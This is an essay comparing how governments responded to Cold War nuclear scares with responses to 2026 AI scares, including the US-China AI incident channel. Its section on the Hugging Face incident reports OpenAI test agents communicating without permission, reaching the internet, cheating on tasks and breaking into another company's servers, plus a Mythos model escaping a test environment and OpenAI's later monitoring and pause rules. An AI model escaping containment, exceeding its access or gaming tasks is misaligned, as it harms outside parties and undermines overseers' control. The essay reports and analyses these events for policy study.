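In May and August 1984, American intelligence agencies issued formal estimates of Soviet intentions. Both concluded that Soviet leaders did not see "a genuine danger of imminent conflict" and that their talk of war was largely propaganda. The analysts reasoned that a government expecting a nuclear attack would have done much more than alert selected air units, as Moscow had. But they did not specify what defensive steps a frightened Soviet government would have taken, and they admitted that they had not examined in detail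 how the Soviets might have interpreted recent NATO exercises. The version that the State Department then requested for NATO allies left out Able Archer.

When Perroots retired in January 1989, he sent his memorandum to senior officials as a protest. It prompted a new study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel independent of the intelligence agencies. The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 officials. In February 1990 it reported that the Soviets had been genuinely worried and that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". But it said it was difficult to gauge how much Soviet military leaders had feared an attack under cover of the exercise.

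The board conceded that it had information the analysts of 1984 had lacked. Much of it came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain and escaped to the West in 1985. The board's main criticism was that the analysts had settled on one explanation and explained away facts that did not fit, when they should have set out several possibilities and compared the risks of being wrong about each. This is good advice whatever Moscow was thinking, because mistaking fear for propaganda could have done far more harm than the opposite mistake.

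The public could not read the board's report until 2015. In November 2025, four decades after Able Archer, the National Security Archive (2025) reported that the State Department had deleted 15 pages about the exercise, including the Perroots memorandum, from its official history.

### Whether Moscow feared an attack

Several historians think the danger is largely a myth. Miles makes the fullest case, using archives from the former Soviet bloc. At its first meeting after the exercise, on 15 November, the Politburo discussed only domestic matters. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said Able Archer had never come to the Politburo's attention. The deputy foreign minister said he had not heard of it, and a senior adviser to the Soviet General Staff remembered great tension but no belief that an attack was likely.

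The Soviet alliance also knew the exercise's script in advance, through East German officers who told their superiors that it did not reflect NATO's view of the real situation. Miles also points out that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the script moved to nuclear use. Leaders who suspected that the exercise was cover for an attack would hardly have ended the alert then.

The claim that Moscow nearly panicked rests heavily on Gordievsky. He recalled an urgent KGB telegram of 8 or 9 November suggesting that preparations for a first strike might have begun, but nobody has found the telegram in the archives. He connected it with RYaN, a KGB project to detect signs of a coming nuclear attack, such as full car parks at government buildings or the mass slaughter of livestock. Miles finds that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. Its designers settled on the final list of 292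 indicators only in 1986, and many intelligence officers thought the project was a waste of time.

Based on the archives, it is unlikely that Soviet leaders were close to ordering a strike. It is less clear what might have happened among the forces in Germany and Poland if NATO had answered the alert with one of its own, because many Soviet military and KGB records remain closed. Local commanders could have misread each other without the Politburo knowing. Soviet officers had acted without Moscow's permission before, when they shot down an American plane over Cuba in 1962. Able Archer was probably less dangerous than its reputation suggests, though nobody yet knows by how much.

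### What Reagan took from it

On 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that his government ought to reassure them. He did not mention Able Archer. The following January he gave a speech calling for better relations. In June 1984 he read a CIA memorandum about the Soviet military measures and called the events "really scary", but the memorandum came too late to have prompted the speech.

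Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, denied in 1988 that the scare had changed Reagan's policy. He said Reagan had always meant to build up American strength in his first term and negotiate in his second, and that Reagan thought the Soviets were either irrationally afraid or pretending to be. The National Security Archive argues that Reagan's diary contradicts this. The diary does suggest that Reagan took Soviet fears more seriously than McFarlane remembered, but he could still have planned the change of policy long before. He was already thinking about nuclear war before the exercise. On 10 October, a month earlier, he had watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and noted that it left him "greatly depressed".

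Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, accepts Miles's account of Moscow but thinks Reagan's belief in a Soviet war scare helped move him towards steadier relations. If so, Reagan drew a useful lesson from a danger that others had exaggerated. This matters for premise 2, that scares drove the learning, because leaders' beliefs about an event can matter more than how close it came to disaster.

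### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The agreement closest in subject to Able Archer came on 15 September 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. The centres, which began work in April 1988, are permanently staffed and exchange routine government notices over a direct link, such as advance warning of a missile test. The hotline remained the channel for leaders in a crisis, while the centres dealt with ordinary events that the other side might misread.

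Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had been promoting nuclear risk reduction centres since about 1982, before either scare, because they worried that an accident or a terrorist's bomb could start a war that neither superpower wanted. The Reagan administration at first preferred to improve the hotline. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to study the centres at their Geneva summit in November 1985. Experts held informal talks in 1986, and formal negotiations took two short rounds in 1987.

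Counted from Able Archer, the response time was three years and ten months, and the groundwork time about a year. But the exercise probably had little to do with the agreement. The closest link is a CIA memorandum from March 1984, which shows that some officials thought it wise to warn Moscow about future nuclear exercises. The senators' persistence and the new Soviet leader explain the centres better. As with the hotline, somebody had worked out the proposal before the politics became favourable.

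### Why near misses look reassuring

People often feel safer after a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked participants to judge a fictional manager who had skipped safety checks on an unmanned spacecraft. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded in one, failed in another, and in a third survived a fault only by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success.

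In a second experiment, students ran a simulated Mars rover for payment, deciding each day whether to drive on and risk damaging its wheels. All of them saw the same data on failures, but the group that also read a paragraph about earlier near misses took more risk.

Feeling safer after an escape can be reasonable. Suppose the chance of disaster is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 50 per cent. Surviving once should then lower the best estimate from 30 per cent to about 24 per cent. But the students already had the failure data, so they had much less reason to revise their estimate.

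Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* explains that the researchers call a near miss "resilient" when good work seems to have prevented the accident and "vulnerable" when only luck seems to have done so. Most people find near misses reassuring until something bad happens.

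On 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported a mass launch of American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the warning, and his superiors accepted his judgement. Miles takes this as evidence that Soviet commanders did not really expect an attack. Others think the world was lucky that Petrov was on duty.

The political scientist Scott Sagan found that organisations make the problem worse. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he studied accidents and false alarms in the American nuclear forces. During the Cuban missile crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their missiles so they could launch them without the usual safeguards, and someone altered the evidence during the later investigation. Sagan argues that people who fear blame report their mistakes badly, that secrecy keeps the reports from others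 who could use them, and that officials later retell close calls as proof that the safeguards worked.

Similar failures can therefore recur. On 28 October 1962 radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. They had confused a test tape with real data just as a satellite came into view. In November 1979 test data again passed for a real attack when a simulated Soviet strike appeared on live American warning screens.

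### Two conventions in five months

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government kept quiet, but radioactive material drifted over Scandinavia, and on 28 April workers at the Forsmark power station in Sweden detected abnormal radiation. Under Swedish pressure, the Soviet government admitted the accident. It evacuated about 116,000 people at first and resettled another 210,000 in later years.

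The response went through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body in Vienna linked to the United Nations:

| Date in 1986 | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 May | The IAEA's board decides to convene experts to draft agreements |
| 21 July to 15 August | Experts from 62 countries agree on two texts |
| 25–29 August | Soviet experts explain the accident at a meeting in Vienna |
| 24–26 September | A special conference adopts both conventions, and governments begin to sign |

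Under the notification convention, a government that has an accident must immediately tell any country that the radiation might affect, either directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then pass on what it knows about the cause, the release and the weather. Every member also names a contact point that must be reachable at all times. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) contains the draft that the experts sent to the board. Under that draft, the convention could take effect once only three countries had consented, and it was in force by the end of October.

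The assistance convention lets a country ask others for experts and equipment. Those countries must answer promptly but may refuse, and the country receiving help stays in charge on its own territory.

These were modest commitments. The country where the accident happens judges whether the release could matter to its neighbours. The notification convention covers reactors, fuel plants, waste and transport, but notice of accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. Members can also opt out of binding procedures for settling disputes. Like the hotline of 1963, the quick agreements of 1986 were about communication, and neither convention made reactors safer. Reactor safety was a harder subject, and governments did not adopt a binding convention on the safety of nuclear power stations until 1994, eight years after the explosion.

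### Why Three Mile Island produced no treaty

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after equipment failed and its operators made mistakes. About 140,000 people temporarily left their homes, although very little radiation escaped. The accident frightened Americans badly and drew the attention of governments from France to the Philippines, but no treaty followed.

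The Option Space, an online publication, compares Chernobyl with Three Mile Island in a study of when scares lead to international agreements. It names five conditions that help, and three of them explain most of the difference here. The first is harm across borders. Chernobyl contaminated farmland in several countries, while Three Mile Island mainly exposed failures that the United States could correct with its own rules. The second is clear attribution. The Swedish readings and the Soviet admission left no doubt about where the fallout came from, whereas the evidence about Able Archer consisted of secret intercepts that experts still interpret differently.

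The third condition is an agency that can act. In 1986 the Soviet Union might have refused to attend a conference called by Western governments, and those governments might have distrusted one called by Moscow. Both sides already belonged to the IAEA, which employed lawyers as well as nuclear experts. It had also produced voluntary guidelines in 1983 and 1984 on emergency help and on exchanging information after an accident. The groundwork therefore took at least two years. The Option Space argues that governments without such an agency would probably have needed years to agree. That is plausible for 62 countries, though the two superpowers had agreed on the hotline in under eight months by negotiating directly.

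This explanation still depends heavily on comparing two accidents that differed in many ways. Chernobyl was far more destructive, and it happened when Gorbachev was starting to allow more openness. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. By then the 1986 conventions already covered notification and assistance, so governments had less reason to write new ones.

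Three Mile Island led to safety reviews that later governments and companies could use. In December 1979 American power companies set up an institute to inspect each other's plants and compare their safety records. In 1982 the IAEA began sending review teams to countries that asked for them. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators around the world formed an association modelled on the American institute, which had by then been inspecting plants for years.

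## The AI scares of 2026 and the response to them

There were two big AI scares in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human, and held it back from general release. In July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

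President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity eight weeks after the Mythos announcement. The hotline had taken almost eight months and the Chernobyl conventions five months. But the order was easier to issue quickly than those agreements, because a president does not need a rival's consent to give orders to his own officials. OpenAI made the changes that best matched the causes of the July incident.

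### What Anthropic announced in April

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, even though automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times. The programs' developers had fixed both flaws by the time of the announcement on 7 April.

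Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It wanted them to find and fix the flaws in their software before attackers had an equally capable model. It warned that securing the world's software might take years, while AI was likely to advance substantially within months, so the head start was bound to be short. By mid-June Anthropic had a successor, Mythos 5, and a public version called Fable 5.

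Some doubt was reasonable because a company has a commercial interest in describing its product as powerful, but outsiders could examine the flaws that developers had fixed. The developer Simon Willison found the restriction justified that same day in his post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (2026).

### How far Washington changed its mind

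In January 2025 Trump had revoked an order by President Biden that required AI developers to test their models and report on them, as the law firm Linklaters recounts. His administration promised not to hinder the industry. After Mythos, officials began to talk differently. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale, and urged the banks to prepare.

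Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that he had taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of testing before release, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The version he signed on 2 June reduced this to a voluntary review of up to 30 days. The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set these deadlines:

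| Task | Due |
|---|---|
| Give priority to defending military and civilian government computers | 2 July |
| Set up a clearinghouse, with industry, to find software flaws and distribute fixes | 2 July |
| Look for federal grants that could pay for AI tools to detect flaws | 2 July |
| Expand the hiring of security specialists | 1 August |
| Create a classified test of models' hacking ability and decide which count as "covered frontier models" | 1 August |
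| Design a voluntary framework for reviewing those models before release | 1 August |

The order's content fits Mythos closely. Anthropic had described a model that finds flaws faster than people can fix them, and half the order is about finding and fixing flaws. The government could also build on Biden's testing requirements from October 2023. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* rates the new benchmark as a stronger basis for reviewing models than Biden's order, even though Trump's order rules out mandatory licensing.

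A White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta met officials on 4 August and agreed to the arrangement, but the administration did not plan to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. It is harder to tell from public reporting how far agencies met the other deadlines. The hiring programme started from a low base of ten people taken on in about six months, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

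Officials acted before the framework was in place. In the second week of June the government barred foreigners from using Fable 5, a step that the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. According to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), this in effect took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market until Anthropic had strengthened their security. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to customers the government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). Think tanks on both right and left concluded that the United States now licensed AI models in practice, the Foundation for American Innovation in *What Should Be Done* (June 2026) and the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*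 (August 2026).

In his order, Trump still aims for American "global AI dominance" and still promises not to burden companies with regulation, so the Al Habtoor Research Centre overstates the change when it describes a shift "from racing ahead to reining in". In Nye's terms, this was simple learning, because the administration tried new methods but kept its goal. The methods were also improvised, which makes them easy to drop. A company that had read only the order could not have predicted what happened to Fable 5 within two weeks.

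### Mythos and talks with China

Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Beijing on 14 May, with AI on the agenda. The day before, Singer (2026) argued in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that models such as Mythos had given the two governments a better reason to talk, because Chinese models would soon have similar abilities and criminals could use a model from either country against both.

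An earlier attempt in Geneva in 2024 had achieved little. The Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted the United States to lift its chip export controls. Singer thought 2026 was more promising partly because China had begun to invest in safety research, and Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks had given results similar to Anthropic's.

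The timing suggests that Mythos made Washington more willing to talk, and the two governments later agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. But Singer was giving Trump a reason to talk, and that doesn't show what persuaded him. The administration had not become less competitive either. A month after the summit, it was restricting foreigners' access to the best American models.

### The Hugging Face incident, day by day

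Most of these dates come from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, which OpenAI published on 26 August 2026 along with a full technical report. "Agents" are AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training tries to communicate with others without permission |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission; an OpenAI team notices such behaviour around this time |
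| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff on call let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Agents cause an outage inside OpenAI, which opens a security investigation |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes repairs; the agents regain access to the internet |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has stopped an intrusion by an unknown AI system |
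| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI informs the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish their reports |

OpenAI took nine days to work out that its own models were responsible for the intrusion, which Hugging Face had by then detected and stopped. People outside the Soviet Union also raised the alarm about Chernobyl, but the Soviet authorities already knew that their reactor had exploded, whereas OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked anyone.

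The missed signs are the most worrying part of the record. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that responders traced it to agents communicating in a way they were not supposed to. In early July OpenAI's security team dealt with the outage without realising what it meant. The leaders of that response did not understand the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. Information held in one part of the company did not reach the people who needed it, which is the kind of failure Sagan found in the nuclear forces.

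The problem was evidently not limited to OpenAI. Anthropic had already reported that Mythos got out of a test environment and emailed a researcher (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*). After July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had entered real systems during tests, and Meta disclosed one or more of its own.

OpenAI published its account much faster than governments have usually explained their nuclear near misses. The first statement came ten days after the break-in and the full report 36 days later. The public waited until 2015 for the American review of Able Archer. Outsiders had to press for some of this openness. Executives at other AI companies demanded details, and on 24 July OpenAI promised a report without giving a date, according to Fortune (2026). Fifteen state attorneys general wrote in August to ask for more, and Alabama's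 attorney general sent a subpoena two days before the report appeared, CyberScoop reported.

### How alarming was it?

The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company had found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public. OpenAI later reported somewhat worse damage, saying that agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private collections of code. But nobody has reported lasting harm to the public.

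The test was also unusual because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. When it later ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software that ordinary customers get, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Scientific American that the system had cheated on a task it was given, not "gone rogue". The security researcher Marcus Hutchins suspected that OpenAI was also advertising. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes him calling the first announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

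Others were more worried. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts that the models had no malicious goals of their own but still thinks the word "rogue" is fair, because breaking into another company was plainly not an acceptable way to pass a test. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist, considers such tests normal but expects people to look back on this one as "an inflection point in AI safety". The models have become capable enough that a badly contained test can damage real systems. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seem ready to acknowledge this.

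The sceptics are right about the harm, but it is not very reassuring that the safeguards had been reduced. Companies have to reduce them to find out what a model can do, so similar tests will continue. OpenAI also expects openly available models to become as capable soon, and their users will decide which safeguards to keep. Hutchins's suspicion fits the July announcement better than the August report, which contains a good deal that would be bad marketing. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and treated it as what Tinsley and colleagues would call a disaster that almost happened.

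### Which changes matched the causes

OpenAI's most useful change was to extend its monitoring. Before July it used software to read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but not during these tests. It now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools in training or in an evaluation. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Any monitoring would have been better than none, but this result probably overstates how well the monitors work, because OpenAI improved its methods with hindsight.

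Monitoring alone would not have been enough, since staff received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. OpenAI has changed what staff must do after an alert. In the most serious cases, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff no longer need proof of danger before they stop a test. The company also promised clearer rules about who can stop work and who can approve restarting it. These changes closely match the failures of May and June.

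OpenAI also found causes in how it trained and tested the models. Training had sometimes rewarded cheating. The test that led to the break-in contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. OpenAI is now training models to report a broken or impossible task and stop. This addresses a deeper cause than monitoring does, but it is harder to know whether it will work, because a model that behaves well in training may meet a situation its trainers did not foresee.

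Of all the responses, OpenAI's pause required the biggest sacrifice. The company stopped one kind of training on the latest models it meant to release, moved staff to safety work, and on 26 August was still holding back its largest planned training run. It also delayed its next flagship, Astra. A company that wanted only good publicity could have given up less. But the delay was short by the standards of arms control. By 17 November the testing firm Artificial Analysis was ranking a model called GPT-6.2 Astra second among all the models it had tested.

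The attack showed that AI models' safeguards against hacking can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face first tried to investigate it with a leading American model, but the safeguards got in the way, so it used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI then gave Hugging Face access to a less restricted model, which helped only that one victim. Anthropic's decision on 6 October to widen access for qualified security teams did more to address the general problem, but it also increased the number of people who can use the models with fewer restrictions.

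### What lawmakers did

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", DW reported. Six House members from both parties proposed another bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to an article on Lieu's website. Audits fit the incident better than a kill switch, because OpenAI could already stop its tests and began to do so on 19 July, when it understood that it needed to. The company had not recognised the danger earlier, and a competent auditor might have noticed that nobody was monitoring the agents.

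On 3 September, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They called the recent reports of agents cheating and hacking a "warning shot" and asked all the leading AI companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. They turned to the companies because they thought AI's advances were "likely to exceed the current speed of government action", which is premise 4. The legislators did not explain how the companies would set the pace or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

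Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a homeland security subcommittee, opened an investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by 1 October. The IAPP, a privacy association, judged that the chance of passing an AI safety law before the November election "may be remote". Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that senators disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead. Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. Liability would give companies a reason to contain their tests properly, but the damage at Hugging Face was so small that the payment might have been small too.

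Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI the day before the hearing, asking a California court to bar the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, wanted compulsory incident reporting and powers to investigate in place before the next serious incident.

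The federal framework of August was the only national measure that officials had completed, but it was a response to the spring's scare and did not fit the summer's well. Under Trump's order, the government gets access to a model in the weeks before its developer plans to release it to trusted partners. The model that did most of the damage in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The framework's text is secret, so it may cover such models, but nothing in the order suggests that it does. The administration also planned to exempt lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), although OpenAI expects such models to catch up soon.

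The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows the limits of checking products before release. Federal officials worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 launched on 9 July. Two days after the launch, agents running with reduced safeguards in OpenAI's own tests were inside Hugging Face's systems.

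## The United States-China channel for AI incidents

On 25 September 2026, two months after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up an incident channel. Either government could use this standing line to warn the other of a serious event involving an AI system. The two governments agreed to set it up about as quickly as Washington and Moscow had agreed to the 1963 hotline. But by early December neither had publicly explained which incidents the channel covers, who will answer it or when it will open.

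### Two years without talks

The first official US-China talks on AI grew out of a November 2023 summit, where President Biden promised Xi that he would convene experts on AI's risks (Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). The two sides met in Geneva in May 2024 but did not meet again. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say the Geneva discussion drifted to politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats.

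Biden and Xi did agree on one point that November, affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In this shared declaration, neither side made its promise conditional on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander think the two governments negotiated only over when and how to announce it, since each already considered the policy sensible. Like the 1963 promise to keep bombs out of orbit, it required neither side to give up anything it was relying on.

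The talks lapsed in 2025, after Biden left office and as Trump escalated a trade war with China. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without an official conversation about the technology. Xiao is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

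In Beijing on 14 May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart the dialogue, five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. MacCarthy and Schonander call that announcement the turning point. Politics also helped. *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China wanted to prolong a truce in the trade war and gain time while its economy was struggling.

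The two sides described the result differently from the start. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "protocol" to stop powerful models from reaching "nonstate actors", such as terrorists and criminals. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed only an "intergovernmental dialogue". Bessent expected discussions to begin within four to eight weeks, according to Karson and Koh in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, but they began after 18 weeks.

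Relations over AI worsened in the meantime. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that anyone could download and that nearly matched the best American ones. American officials accused Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. That month *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials supported the talks. They argued that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which was a sensible case to make to Americans but can't have reassured Beijing.

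By September, many people in the AI industry were calling on governments to act. Both governments at first suspected that the warnings were meant to help the other side. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. China's leaders and state-backed media accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "fearmongering" to give the United States an advantage.

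### The September proposal

On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan offices lent by JPMorgan. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as communication and nothing like a treaty, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Greer said that export controls on chips were not part of the talks.

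The talks left out chips, a subject that had helped derail the Geneva meeting. The delegations also matched this time, at least at the top, because both consisted of economic officials. But trade negotiators may not know what to ask about an escaped AI agent. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". If AI stays within the trade talks, a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI dialogue.

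American aims had widened since May, when Bessent talked about keeping models from criminals. In September he named runaway agents as one of the main risks, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). The July break-in at Hugging Face is the most likely reason. If so, Mythos helped restart the talks and the break-in influenced what the officials discussed.

### Comparing the two official texts

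The White House published its account late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit, and China published its own the next day. They differ in small ways:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
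| The channel | They "agreed to establish" it for SI incidents | They "agree to establish" it for AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" (SI) is Trump's preferred name for AI, though others usually use it for systems far beyond today's. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. It does not appear in the Chinese text. The wording probably doesn't matter much, although officials who later try to define an "SI incident" will have to agree on what SI means.

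The sentences about the channel are otherwise almost identical, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording. Both describe the channel as a future step, without defining an incident, naming an office or setting a deadline. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the dialogue and channel seventh.

After the eight points, the Chinese text adds that the two countries' armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Wang Zichen, a Beijing analyst, told the Associated Press that such working-level arrangements could make stability depend less on the two leaders' friendship (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

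### The Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He repeated that they had agreed to set up a direct line for serious incidents. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

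Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The agency's Russian-language report, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), adds that Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

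The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026).

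Taken literally, the understanding goes well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the reports of it rest on Bessent's remarks, and "involved" is a weak requirement, since even an officer who has seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine is involved in the decision. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

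### How quickly the agreement came

The Soviet Union accepted the idea of a hotline in 1963, five months and eight days after the Cuban missile crisis ended. Washington and Moscow then took 11 weeks to sign a memorandum on how the hotline would work, and ten more to open it. Washington and Beijing announced the AI channel five months and 18 days after the Mythos announcement. If they kept to the hotline's timetable, they would sign a memorandum around 10 December 2026 and open the channel in February 2027.

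The governments have neither signed a detailed agreement nor announced a working line, so the response time is still running. The groundwork time was at least 22 months, from Ruhl's proposal for an AI hotline in June 2024 to the Mythos announcement. Two rivals on bad terms agreed in principle within half a year, which so far supports the optimists on premise 3, that the learning took years. But like the Cold War hotline, a channel for incidents requires neither side to give up any capability, so it shows little about how long agreeing to limit AI would take.

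### The plans that officials could have used

Ruhl proposed a hotline for accidents involving both civilian and military AI, or an explicit agreement to discuss them on existing lines. The proposal drew on the 1963 hotline and on a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other of nuclear weapons accidents and, in advance, of planned missile launches. The AI equivalent could include notice of major training runs and new military systems.

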